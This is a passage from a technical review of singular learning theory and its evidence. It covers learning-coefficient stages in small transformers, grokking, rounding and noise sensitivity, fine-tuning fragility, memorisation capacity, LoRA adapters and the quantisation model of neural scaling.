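| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | To continue repeated patterns, using induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No major change found |

They tested each of these changes separately. The network's predictions were closest to those of a table of token pairs at around step 900. Until then, setting its position information to zero barely affected the loss, but afterwards it increased it. In the third and fourth stages, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token. During the fourth, two heads in the second layer began to find earlier occurrences of the current token, which completed the induction circuit. The network's predictions late in a text then improved relative to its predictions near the start.

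When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the run with five random seeds, the first four stages appeared every time, but in three of the runs the last stage split in two. The stage boundaries also depend on how densely the checkpoints are spaced, how much the curve is smoothed and how flat it must be to count as level. They suspect that their 5,000-token vocabulary made the first plateau more prominent, because individual token pairs are more frequent in a small vocabulary.

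### The size of the numbers

The changes in LLC add up to about 58, which is tiny for a network with 3.4 million weights, largely because the resolution is coarse. With 5 million training sequences, the standard choice of β = 1/log n would give an nβ of about 324,000, roughly 15,000 times the paper's value of 21.7. At the paper's settings, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute half its full value. The curve can show when the network changed, but it does not estimate how many directions the 5 billion training tokens fixed.

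Hoogland and colleagues chose a low nβ because a higher value requires smaller sampling steps and longer runs. In a second network, described below, they kept nβ constant and varied the data available to the sampler from 1,024 to 524,288 sequences. Beyond a certain number of sequences, the estimates hardly changed, as expected if nβ sets the resolution.

The formula for competing phases also gives implausible results with these LLC values. For the second stage, in which the loss fell by 1.22 and the LLC rose by 22.5, it gives a critical sample size n* of about 80 sequences. For the fourth stage, it gives about 100. But training entered these stages only after 90,000 and 850,000 sequences. The coarse LLC estimates may explain part of the gap, and gradient descent may need far more data than the posterior. Either way, the changes in this run cannot be treated as data-driven transitions whose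 n* could be read from the curve.

### Stages in which the LLC fell

The second network learned *in-context linear regression*. Each sequence contains up to eight input-output pairs, where the input is four numbers and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights of the sum differ between sequences, so the network has to infer them from the earlier pairs. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 52,000 parameters on 128 million such sequences, each used once.

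| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned to predict zero, the best guess that ignores the earlier pairs |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to infer the rule from the earlier pairs |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Became worse on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Remained fragile on large inputs, while many internal weights shrank to zero |
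| 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | No major change found |

Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the LLC fell by 56 while the loss kept improving slightly. Meanwhile, many of the weights that scale the network's internal features went to zero. Once a feature's scale is zero, the later weights that multiply it have little or no effect, so the loss no longer constrains them. This probably explains part of the fall, but Hoogland and colleagues could not establish how much. They trained this network without weight decay, so no explicit penalty pushed the weights towards zero.

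Watanabe's formula does not predict this order. A phase with both a lower loss and a lower LLC has the lower free energy at every n, ignoring smaller terms such as the effect of the prior. The posterior would therefore have favoured the later solution from the start, but training reached the more complex one first. The same mismatch occurs in the language model's third stage, when both quantities fell as the previous-token heads strengthened. These cases fit poorly with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every transition during training matches a transition of the posterior at some n. They do not refute it, because the estimates are coarse and the weights were not at minima.

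A simpler version of the language model, with one attention layer, behaved similarly. Its LLC dropped between steps 400 and 900, as it approached its best predictions from token pairs.

Some changes in behaviour are not marked by a stage boundary. Early in its second stage, the regression network got better at predicting early outputs in a sequence but temporarily worse at predicting later ones. The LLC rose throughout. In the language model's last stage, the loss fell by 0.34, almost as much as when the induction heads formed, while the LLC barely changed. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to produce separate stages, so a flat LLC curve is weak evidence that a network has stopped learning.

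In the regression network, two measures of curvature, the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues, revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Both began to decrease at around step 20,000, when the LLC was still rising. The LLC curve therefore reflects more than changes in curvature, although the two-weight example shows that curvature can affect it.

### Later evidence for the stages

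Hoogland and colleagues call their results suggestive and do not claim that changes in the LLC cause structures to form. Later work has mostly built on the stages by measuring other quantities or studying other kinds of training.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* measures how giving one training example more weight changes the loss on another. When a network moves between two solutions, this influence should peak or change sign, most strongly for examples on which the solutions disagree. The paper tested this on a small linear network that learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds. At first, giving "dog" more weight lowered the loss on "sparrow", since both are animals, but later it raised it. Removing an example for a short period hurt learning most when the example's influence was at its peak.

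In language models, the paper reports that influence, for example between tokens in repeated patterns, changes suddenly around known stages. This supports the timing of the stages using a quantity other than the LLC. The evidence is not fully independent, because the influence measure uses the same kind of sampler as the LLC estimate and Hoogland worked on both papers.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with *regret*, the gap between an agent's average reward and the best achievable. In its version of the free energy formula, n is the number of episodes of experience. The formula predicts that agents should progress from simple strategies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

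They tested this on an agent searching a grid for a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret dropped sharply and the LLC rose sharply.

This design has the advantage that the theory predicted the direction of both changes, though not their timing. The falling LLC in the regression transformer shows that complexity does not always increase as performance improves.

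### Grokking with a fixed dataset

In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, with no new data, begins to predict unseen examples correctly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracked the LLC through this process in networks that learned addition modulo 53, where sums wrap around to zero at 53 (50 + 10 gives 7). Each network trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums, so n was about 1,124 throughout.

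The main result averages 100 runs of a network with 1,024 hidden units, with the LLC measured at nβ = 30 at every checkpoint. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low for a long time. The LLC rose to a peak, then declined as accuracy on unseen sums climbed. Its curve closely followed the loss on unseen sums, although the sampler used only the training data.

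Since n did not change, no data-driven transition can have occurred. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one whose LLC is lower by 1 has about n times the posterior probability, here 1,124 times. A posterior based on the same data would therefore have given the simpler solution more probability from the first step. The delay occurred because the optimiser took a long time to reach that solution. The paper warns against treating training time as sample size.

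After both accuracies had levelled off, the LLC fell substantially further before reaching a plateau, although the network's answers stayed the same. The sum of the Hessian eigenvalues, which had risen and fallen with the LLC until the accuracies levelled off, began to increase. The paper suggests that continued training, partly through weight decay, simplified the network while making the loss steeper in the remaining directions.

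The paper also derives formulas for the LLC, but they do not explain why it falls, so the claim that generalising solutions are simpler rests on the measured curves. For the network in the main experiment, the formula for the generalising solution gives 80,896, while the memorising solution should be between about 2,800 and 27,100, which is the reverse of the order in the paper's account. These values are not comparable, because the calculation for memorisation holds the first layer fixed and so leaves out most of the weights. The generalising solution would have a lower LLC if it used only a few distinct hidden units, but in the experiments the final LLC rose in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though all the networks generalised.

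Higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak LLC. This fits the idea that noisier training avoids complex solutions, but the learning rate could affect the delay and the peak separately.

### Free energy and the length of the delay

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, asked whether free energy can explain how long grokking takes. In chemistry, the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on its activation energy. By analogy, Lakkapragada proposed that the logarithm of the time between memorisation and generalisation should be proportional to the difference in free energy between the two solutions, calculated from the loss and the LLC.

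The first test used 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, again with 40% of the sums. Only 168 grokked. Among these, the free-energy difference was related to the delay in the direction that Lakkapragada expected, but it explained little of the variation in the delay.

Even the slope is hard to interpret. The paper's formula implies an upward slope, yet the paper counts a downward slope as support. The analysis also left out the 332 networks that did not grok during training. Some of them might have grokked later, so the sample probably excludes the longest delays.

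In the second test, 60 small networks learned to store several features in a few dimensions, a task similar to the one with the pentagon and hexagon. Lakkapragada counted a segment of training as a transition if the smoothed loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease during that segment. This time the slope was upward, but a simpler method of detecting transitions gave a downward slope. Lakkapragada considered the test inconclusive.

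A more basic problem is that reaction times in chemistry depend on the height of the barrier between two states, not on their energy difference. Two solutions can differ greatly in free energy and still have a high barrier between them, which may be why no training run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Lakkapragada proposes a method for estimating barriers as the next step.

The free-energy differences also depend on the accuracy of the LLC estimates, which Lakkapragada tested on simpler models. For products of two matrices of limited rank, the estimates followed the theoretical curve, with coefficients about 13% too low. For polynomials, they were well below half the number of coefficients, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range. The sampler's limited resolution explains this better than Lakkapragada's claim that different polynomials become identical on a limited range,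 since two polynomials that agree on a whole interval must be the same. If inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output by at most a millionth, which the sampler cannot detect.

A low LLC is not a reliable sign of generalisation when comparing different types of network either. Lakkapragada also compared a wide ReLU network meant to memorise a sine-like function with a small model suited to learning the function's true form. The wide network had the lower LLC because many of its parameters were redundant.

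### Before or after the event

Almost all of these studies interpreted the LLC in retrospect. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve using the whole run, so the position of each boundary depended partly on later checkpoints. They also chose which behaviours to examine after finding the boundaries, which made a match easier to find. The repeated runs show that the boundaries are reproducible, but are weaker evidence that each one marks the change assigned to it.

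In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same internal features during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the network's outputs showed any sign of the circuit. But the researchers knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished circuit.

The LLC seems more likely to give a warning in grokking, where it peaked before accuracy on unseen sums rose. However, an observer could recognise the peak only after the curve had turned down, and the published curve is an average over 100 runs, so the order may differ in individual runs. To test the peak as a warning, researchers would have to choose a rule for detecting it on some runs and apply that rule unchanged to others, including runs that never generalise.

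## Indirect evidence from language models

Retraining a large language model on many amounts of text would be very expensive. Researchers have instead measured properties that should change if more text fixes more combinations of a model's weights: how compressible the model is, how well it tolerates rounding and noise, how much information it stores, and how large an add-on it needs to learn new data. These properties also depend on other things, especially the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps.

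### Compression and the learning coefficient

Suppose a sender has to transmit a dataset to a receiver who has the same untrained network. The sender can first send trained weights, then the data encoded using the trained network's predictions. Better predictions make the encoded data shorter. Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best weights are those that give the shortest total message.

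Rounding the weights shortens the part of the message that encodes them, but if it raises the loss per example by ε, it lengthens the part that encodes the data by nε. In a model with learning coefficient λ, specifying the weights to within an excess loss of ε takes about λ log(1/ε) nats, so the total length is smallest at ε = λ/n. With λ = 50 and n = 10,000, the best tolerance is 0.005, the weights take about 265 nats, and rounding them adds 50 nats to the encoding of the data. The best tolerance shrinks as n grows, so with more data the same solution should be sent more precisely.

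*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that singular models have a code of this kind. The code's length exceeds the ideal by the complexity terms in Watanabe's free energy formula, plus a bounded remainder. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Neither assumption is likely to hold for text.

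They then tested whether models with a higher LLC are harder to compress. They used nine models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. The checkpoints ranged from about 4 billion to 190 billion training tokens. The main test was *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and found how many values they needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5 nats per token. Sixteen values, for example, take 4 bits per weight.

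The required number of values rose almost in a straight line with the estimated LLC. For each model, a line explained at least 98% of the variation, although the fits covered only a selected range of checkpoints. The relation was weaker for other kinds of compression:

- When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC were mostly harder to compress, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model stopped following the trend late in training.
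- Tolerance to noise mostly fell as the LLC rose if the noise was proportional to each weight. With noise of a fixed size the pattern was mixed, probably because the weights themselves changed in size.
- Removing attention heads gave curves too ragged to compare with the LLC.

Even the close fit for quantisation doesn't show that the LLC explains compressibility, because the LLC and the required number of values both rose during training. The curves looked much the same when Urdshals and colleagues plotted that number against the training step instead. Pythia's learning rate also fell for almost all of training, which alone can make a model more sensitive to rounding.

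The LLC estimates are also far too small to be read literally. They were in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, whereas scaling-law fits imply learning capacities in the billions. The paper's formula for the bits needed per weight is

bits per weight ≈ (LLC / number of weights) × log₂(1/ε)

With an LLC of 300, 70 million weights and ε = 0.5, this gives about four millionths of a bit per weight, but a weight needs a whole bit to store even two values. The sampler also explored a much wider region than the rounding test. It used nβ = 30, so an estimate of 100 means its samples had an average loss 3.3 nats per token above the checkpoint's, nearly seven times the tolerance for rounding. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the values are unrealistic. The results support using the LLC to rank checkpoints of one model, but not to count the directions that the text has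 fixed.

### Why more text might leave less slack

If training on more text fixes more combinations of weights, the weights can move in fewer directions without raising the loss. Near a minimum, adding random noise with standard deviation δ to every weight raises the loss by about ½δ² times the sum of the Hessian eigenvalues. With δ = 0.01, the loss rises by 0.05 if 1,000 directions have curvature 1, and by 0.5 if 10,000 do.

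Because the noise is the same at every n, extra damage after more training means that the weights have changed. However, the damage depends on total curvature, not on the number of directions. Adding one direction with a curvature of 9,000 to the original 1,000 directions would increase the damage as much as adding 9,000 directions with a curvature of 1. The test can also miss growth in the number of directions. If a model has 100 directions with curvatures of 1/i² and training adds the next 900 in the series, the number of directions with some curvature rises tenfold, but the damage rises by only about half a per cent.

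### Rounding damage and the learning rate

The first systematic evidence came in 2024. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, then rounded their weights. The rise in loss approximately followed

damage ∝ n^0.51 × (number of parameters)^(−0.34) × e^(−bits/0.59)

Training on ten times as much text multiplies the damage from rounding by 3.2, using ten times as many parameters divides it by 2.2, and removing one bit of precision multiplies it by 5.4. The benefit of extra text shrinks while the damage grows, so beyond some point more training makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues observed this in heavily trained small models at low precision. They suggested that a model stores more information in its weights when it is trained on more text, which is similar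 to the idea that more data constrains more directions.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found almost the same exponent, 0.53, in Pythia checkpoints trained on up to 206 billion tokens. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that 4-bit error still grew with the number of training tokens, and fell with model size, when models could adapt to rounding during training.

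In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that these trends come mainly from the learning rate. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which lets the weights settle into narrower valleys of the loss. One example is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. Rounding damage rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and jumped when the learning rate fell.

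In a controlled experiment, they also trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate, made copies at several points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate of each copy. The damage was similar in all the copies, despite an eightfold difference in n. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the original schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout training, the damage again grew with n. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one.

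This is strong evidence that much of the earlier trend came from the schedule, but it doesn't rule out an effect of data. The 70-million-parameter model still became more fragile, and Kumar and colleagues had found the same trend in a 30-million-parameter model under a different schedule. Small models may run out of spare capacity sooner. But tokens per parameter can't fully explain the trend, since SmolLM3 had been trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter before its damage jumped.

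The learning rate also affects effective dimension. In the 160-million-parameter model, the sum of the Hessian eigenvalues was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell. The number of eigenvalues above a fixed cutoff could therefore rise after training on very little additional text. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher learning rates and averaging the weights of several checkpoints both gave flatter minima and less rounding damage. When rounded to 3 bits, an average of checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase had a lower loss than any of the copies trained with a lowered learning rate.

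### Outliers and the spread of errors

Rounding can also raise the loss more because a few values have become very large. The largest value in a group usually sets the spacing between the allowed values. If that value becomes ten times larger, the rounding errors of all the others grow about tenfold, and the rise in loss can grow a hundredfold, even if the curvature is unchanged.

*S2D* (2026) reports that outliers in a model's *activations*, the signals passed between its layers, become more severe with longer training. It attributes the outliers to growth in the weight matrices' *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch its input. Shrinking only the components that stretch the input most reduced the outliers and improved accuracy after rounding. Activation outliers are a less direct explanation for Kumar and colleagues' results, because their test rounded only the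 weights.

Design choices can also make a large difference to how well a model tolerates rounding. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with an optimiser other than Adam, the standard one, and with changes to the architecture that prevent outliers. It tolerated 4-bit rounding much better than a comparison model trained with Adam. According to the survey, the experiment did not separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the architecture.

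Tolerance to rounding also depends on how errors spread through the network. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compared trained models with randomly initialised ones that had similar rounding errors in their weights. In the trained models, the error added by each layer tended to oppose the error from earlier layers, so the total grew slowly. Training can therefore increase a model's tolerance in one way while reducing it in another, so the net damage from rounding does not show how many directions the text has constrained.

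### Overtrained models and fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller dataset, also moves the weights, so a model with less slack should lose more of its earlier abilities. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored up to 3% lower than the earlier checkpoint on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Its general performance fell to the level of a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. They did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

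The OLMo checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of data. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained separate small models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens, with no exceptions in the main experiment.

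This is better evidence of lost slack than the rounding tests, because the size of the noise does not depend on outliers. The experiment measured damage by the rise in *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss. This biases it against the result, because the same rise in loss adds less perplexity to a better model. But training on more text also meant more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations.

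*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found a different pattern in larger models. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, sensitivity to noise was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. SmolLM3's forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same time.

Rofin and colleagues found that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning also preserved more of the original abilities in four models with about a billion parameters each, even when they compared models with the same loss on the fine-tuning data. A limit on how much a model can store would not by itself explain this difference, but the researchers do not rule one out. They also acknowledge that their evidence linking the learning rate to sensitivity is correlational.

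### How much a model can store

Estimates of memory capacity show more directly what happens as a dataset outgrows a model. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of random tokens. Because these sequences have no patterns to learn, a model can predict their tokens better than chance only by storing information about the particular sequences. They measured this information as the number of bits by which the model shortens the sequences' encoding.

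The total information stored grew with n and then reached a plateau roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not increase storage.

For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits. Each sequence had 64 random tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The model's capacity was therefore full at about 35,700 sequences (25.1 million / 704), or 2.3 million tokens, which is roughly one token for every three parameters.

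Ordinary text is more predictable. If a good model needs 3 bits to encode each token, the same capacity could hold 8.4 million tokens, or 1.2 per parameter. Developers commonly train language models on 20 tokens per parameter or far more, which is normally much more text than the models could store word for word.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, with a separate run for each dataset size. On small datasets, the models stored more information about particular examples as n grew. Once the dataset exceeded their capacity, at around 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, this information decreased and the loss on new text began to fall, because the models had started to learn patterns shared between examples. Since these results compare separate runs rather than checkpoints from a single run, they link the change in solution to n.

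The number of bits a model stores does not determine how many directions the data constrain. An average of 3.6 bits per parameter could mean that the data fix every parameter to one of about 12 values, or that they fix half of the parameters to one of about 150 values and leave the rest free. The plateau may also not be permanent. The stored total was lower on the largest random datasets, which Morris and colleagues attribute to unfinished training. Some of this decline could remain even after full training, because a regular model with far more examples than parameters absorbs only about half a nat (0.72 bits) of noise per parameter.

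Other methods give different capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained about 0.78 bits per parameter with random labels. Total capacity again grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and this finding is more consistent than any particular value for bits per parameter.

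### Adapters and the size of the fine-tuning dataset

An adapter lets researchers vary the number of trainable parameters without changing the original model. The usual method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, whose shared dimension is called the *rank*. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, rank 8 requires 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million.

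In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token experiment with adapters. On a small model, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights could change. On the pretrained language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter with 550,000 parameters stored 93% of the information in 1,600 sequences but only 54% of the information in 3,200. Doubling the dataset increased the total stored by only about 16%.

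For arbitrary information, then, the adapter has to grow roughly in proportion to n. In the small model, storage grew as the rank to the power 1.13, so storing twice as much took about 1.85 times the rank. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) similarly found that, at a fixed rank, recall fell as the number of knowledge items grew, and it fell earlier at lower ranks.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) measured growth in the number of directions more directly, by counting the prominent new ones that fine-tuning introduced into a model's weight matrices. With rank-8 adapters, larger datasets produced more of them. With rank-1 adapters, the number stayed about the same, perhaps because the adapter was already at its limit.

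Ordinary tasks often need far fewer parameters than memorisation does, because the examples share a pattern. Urdshals and colleagues cite a case in which training 200 parameters achieved 90% of the performance of fine-tuning a model with 335 million. Extra rank can even reduce accuracy. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites an experiment with 15,000 examples in which raising the rank from 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to 80.3%. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) cites an upper bound on the excess error that grows as √(rank/n), so doubling the rank requires twice as much data to keep the same guarantee. This bound does not establish how large an adapter a given dataset needs.

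Batch size can distort these comparisons. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) compared adapters on 25,000 to 200,000 mathematics problems and found that larger datasets worked well with larger batches. Raising the rank beyond a moderate level brought little improvement. Researchers who keep the batch size fixed as n grows could therefore blame poor results on too few trainable parameters when the batch size is the cause.

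The number of parameters doesn't determine an adapter's capacity either. Tan and colleagues compared adapters with about 37,000 parameters each and found that those on feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much information as those on attention layers. In a randomly initialised model, adding a single trainable number that scaled the outputs raised an adapter's storage from 0.71 to 3.23 bits per parameter. Measured capacity also depended on training time, and was 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. The training objective changed how much of the capacity an adapter used. At the same accuracy on three-digit addition, adapters trained on correct answers stored about three times as much information about their particular examples as adapters trained by reinforcement learning.

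### Where the measurements agree

The measurements agree most clearly about model size. At the same n, rounding damages larger models less. OLMo's 7-billion-parameter version did not show the fine-tuning problem seen in the smaller one, and larger models and adapters can store more before they reach capacity. We would expect all of these results if a given amount of text fixes a smaller share of a larger model.

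The results are less consistent on how effective dimension grows with n. In the memory experiments, which retrained models on separate datasets, stored information rose with n until it reached a limit. Sensitivity to rounding and noise rose with n in small models, but in larger ones it stayed roughly flat over trillions of tokens until the learning rate fell. Effective dimension may still have grown during the flat stretch, because directions with little curvature barely affect sensitivity to rounding and noise.

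None of these measurements estimates λ directly. The number of stored bits depends on both how many directions are fixed and how precisely each is fixed, rounding damage mostly reflects the steepest directions, and the Pythia LLC estimates have an unrealistic scale. A more informative experiment would be to train one model at a constant learning rate, copy it at several values of n, and then lower the learning rate of every copy in the same way. Measuring the LLC and noise tolerance of each copy would show whether the two still rise together when the schedule is the same.

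## Why a smooth loss curve does not rule out sudden changes

Test loss and effective dimension usually change smoothly as the amount of data grows, yet in several solvable models individual structures appeared abruptly. Both can be true if a network learns very many separate skills, each at its own threshold. Each skill then produces a step too small to see in the total loss.

### The quantisation model

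*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into formulas. It defines a *quantum* as a skill or piece of knowledge that a network either has or lacks entirely, such as a fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list. (The term is unrelated to the quantisation that rounds a model's weights.) Some skills help with far more examples than others, and the researchers assume that networks learn the most widely used ones first.

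Suppose that each example depends on exactly one skill, and that the k-th most common skill has the frequency

p_k = k^(−(1+s))/ζ

where s is positive and ζ is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose also that a network learns a skill once its training set contains τ examples that use it. Among n examples, about n·p_k use skill k, so the network learns every skill up to the rank K at which n·p_K = τ. This gives

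K ∝ n^(1/(1+s))

The excess loss comes only from examples whose skill is still missing. Their share of the data is proportional to K^(−s), so

excess loss ∝ n^(−s/(1+s))

For s = 0.5 and τ = 100, the numbers are as follows.

| Skills learned | Training examples needed | Share of examples whose skill is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 62% |
| 10 | 8,300 | 24% |
| 100 | 260,000 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 8.3 million | 2.4% |

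Learning the thousandth skill lowers the overall excess loss by only 0.05%. About one example in 83,000 uses this skill, and on those examples the excess loss disappears all at once.

### What the loss curve says about the number of skills

In the quantisation model, the learning capacity C(n) grows as n^(1/(1+s)), the same power of n as the number of skills. If a skill saves g nats on each example that uses it, the full formula is

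C(n) = τ·g·K/(1 + s)

so every new skill raises the capacity by the same amount. The scaling-law fits for language models then imply that ten times as much text multiplies the number of skills by 5.2 (Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit) or 4.3 (the re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues).

The loss curve does not determine the number of skills, because many skills that each take few tokens to learn can produce the same curve as fewer skills that each take more. The original fit gives a capacity of 50 billion at a trillion tokens. If each skill saves 1 nat per use, that capacity corresponds to about 70 million skills when each takes 1,000 relevant tokens to learn, but to about 700,000 when each takes 100,000.

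The curve also doesn't show which skill will appear next, and the order depends partly on chance. With τ = 100, the number of relevant examples in a random training set has a standard deviation of about 10, so the n at which a skill appears varies by about 10%. That is enough to move the hundredth skill in the table about seven places up or down the order.

Competition between phases would also produce a nearly fixed τ. Learning skill k lowers the loss by g·p_k. If it also raises the learning coefficient by Δλ, the posterior favours learning the skill once n·g·p_k exceeds Δλ·log n, that is, when the data contain more than (Δλ·log n)/g relevant examples. With Δλ = 5 and g = 1, the threshold is about 46 examples at n = 10,000 and 69 at n = 1,000,000. This holds only if all skills are equally complex and independent of one another.

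### Tests of the model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data designed to fit it. Their task had 500 subtasks with power-law frequencies (s = 0.4). In each subtask, the network received 100 random bits and a marker identifying the subtask, and had to output whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. They trained networks on between 10,000 and 5 million examples, for up to 200,000 steps each.

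With n varied separately from the limit on training steps, the networks failed at each subtask below a rough threshold in n and succeeded above it, while the average loss fell roughly as the predicted n^(−0.29). This is good evidence that many thresholds can add up to a smooth curve, but it does not show that natural data have the same structure.

For language, Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, so this test concerns model size rather than n. The loss on some tokens dropped at a single size, but on most tokens it fell at several. They interpret this as a sign that predicting most tokens takes several skills. They acknowledge that the underlying learning might instead be gradual, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run of each size.

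"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for individual skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how training on each one would change the model's weights. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing number sequences. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08 and an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agreement is weak support for the prediction, because most groups each involved predicting a single token, and word frequencies in ordinary text already follow a power law with an exponent near −1.

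The relation between the exponents for model size and data is a stricter test. If model size limits the number of skills a model can learn, and each skill takes the same number of parameters, loss falls as a power of model size with some exponent s. The exponent for data should then be s/(1+s), which is always smaller than s. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, which predicts 0.25 for data, close to the fitted 0.28. The re-fit has an exponent of 0.35 for parameters, which predicts 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.37.

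*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantisation model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino model", in which a network learns skills one after another. If every skill takes equally long, the number learned grows in proportion to training time, and loss scales with the same exponent in training time as in model size.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeated training on the same text cannot teach rare skills that the text does not contain. In its version of the model, the number of parameters and the amount of unique text jointly limit the number of skills, so adding parameters helps less when unique text is scarce.

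### A proof for shallow networks

The quantisation model assumes that skills do not interfere with one another. Ren, Nichani and colleagues proved in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) that this is approximately true in one kind of network. As in Nguyen and Barbier's model, a student network must learn the directions that a teacher's hidden units respond to. The strength of unit p is proportional to p^(−β). Training uses a new example at every step, so the number of steps equals n.

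Each direction has a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. In a typical case, the squared overlap x between a student unit and its teacher unit grows at a rate proportional to x², which gives

x(t) = x₀/(1 − t/T)

while x is small. The time T is shorter for stronger teacher units. If x₀ is 0.001, the overlap is 0.002 halfway to T, 0.01 at 90% of T and 0.1 at 99%. Soon afterwards, the student unit matches the teacher unit almost exactly, and its contribution to the loss disappears. This lets the remaining units learn other directions.

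With a fixed learning rate, the total loss falls as a power law in the number of steps, with exponent (2β − 1)/β. If the learning rate is tuned to the total amount of data, the exponent is (2β − 1)/(2β). For β = 0.8, these exponents are 0.75 and 0.375. The smaller exponent equals the quantisation model's prediction, because unit p contributes an amount proportional to p^(−2β) to the loss, so 1 + s = 2β. The larger exponent may help explain why the quantisation model underestimates progress within a single run.

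In a simulation with 1,024 teacher units, the steps again added up to a smooth curve with close to the predicted slope. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, perpendicular directions and an activation function that causes long plateaus, so the abruptness of each transition follows partly from these assumptions. The new result is that the transitions stay nearly independent when the student learns many units at once.

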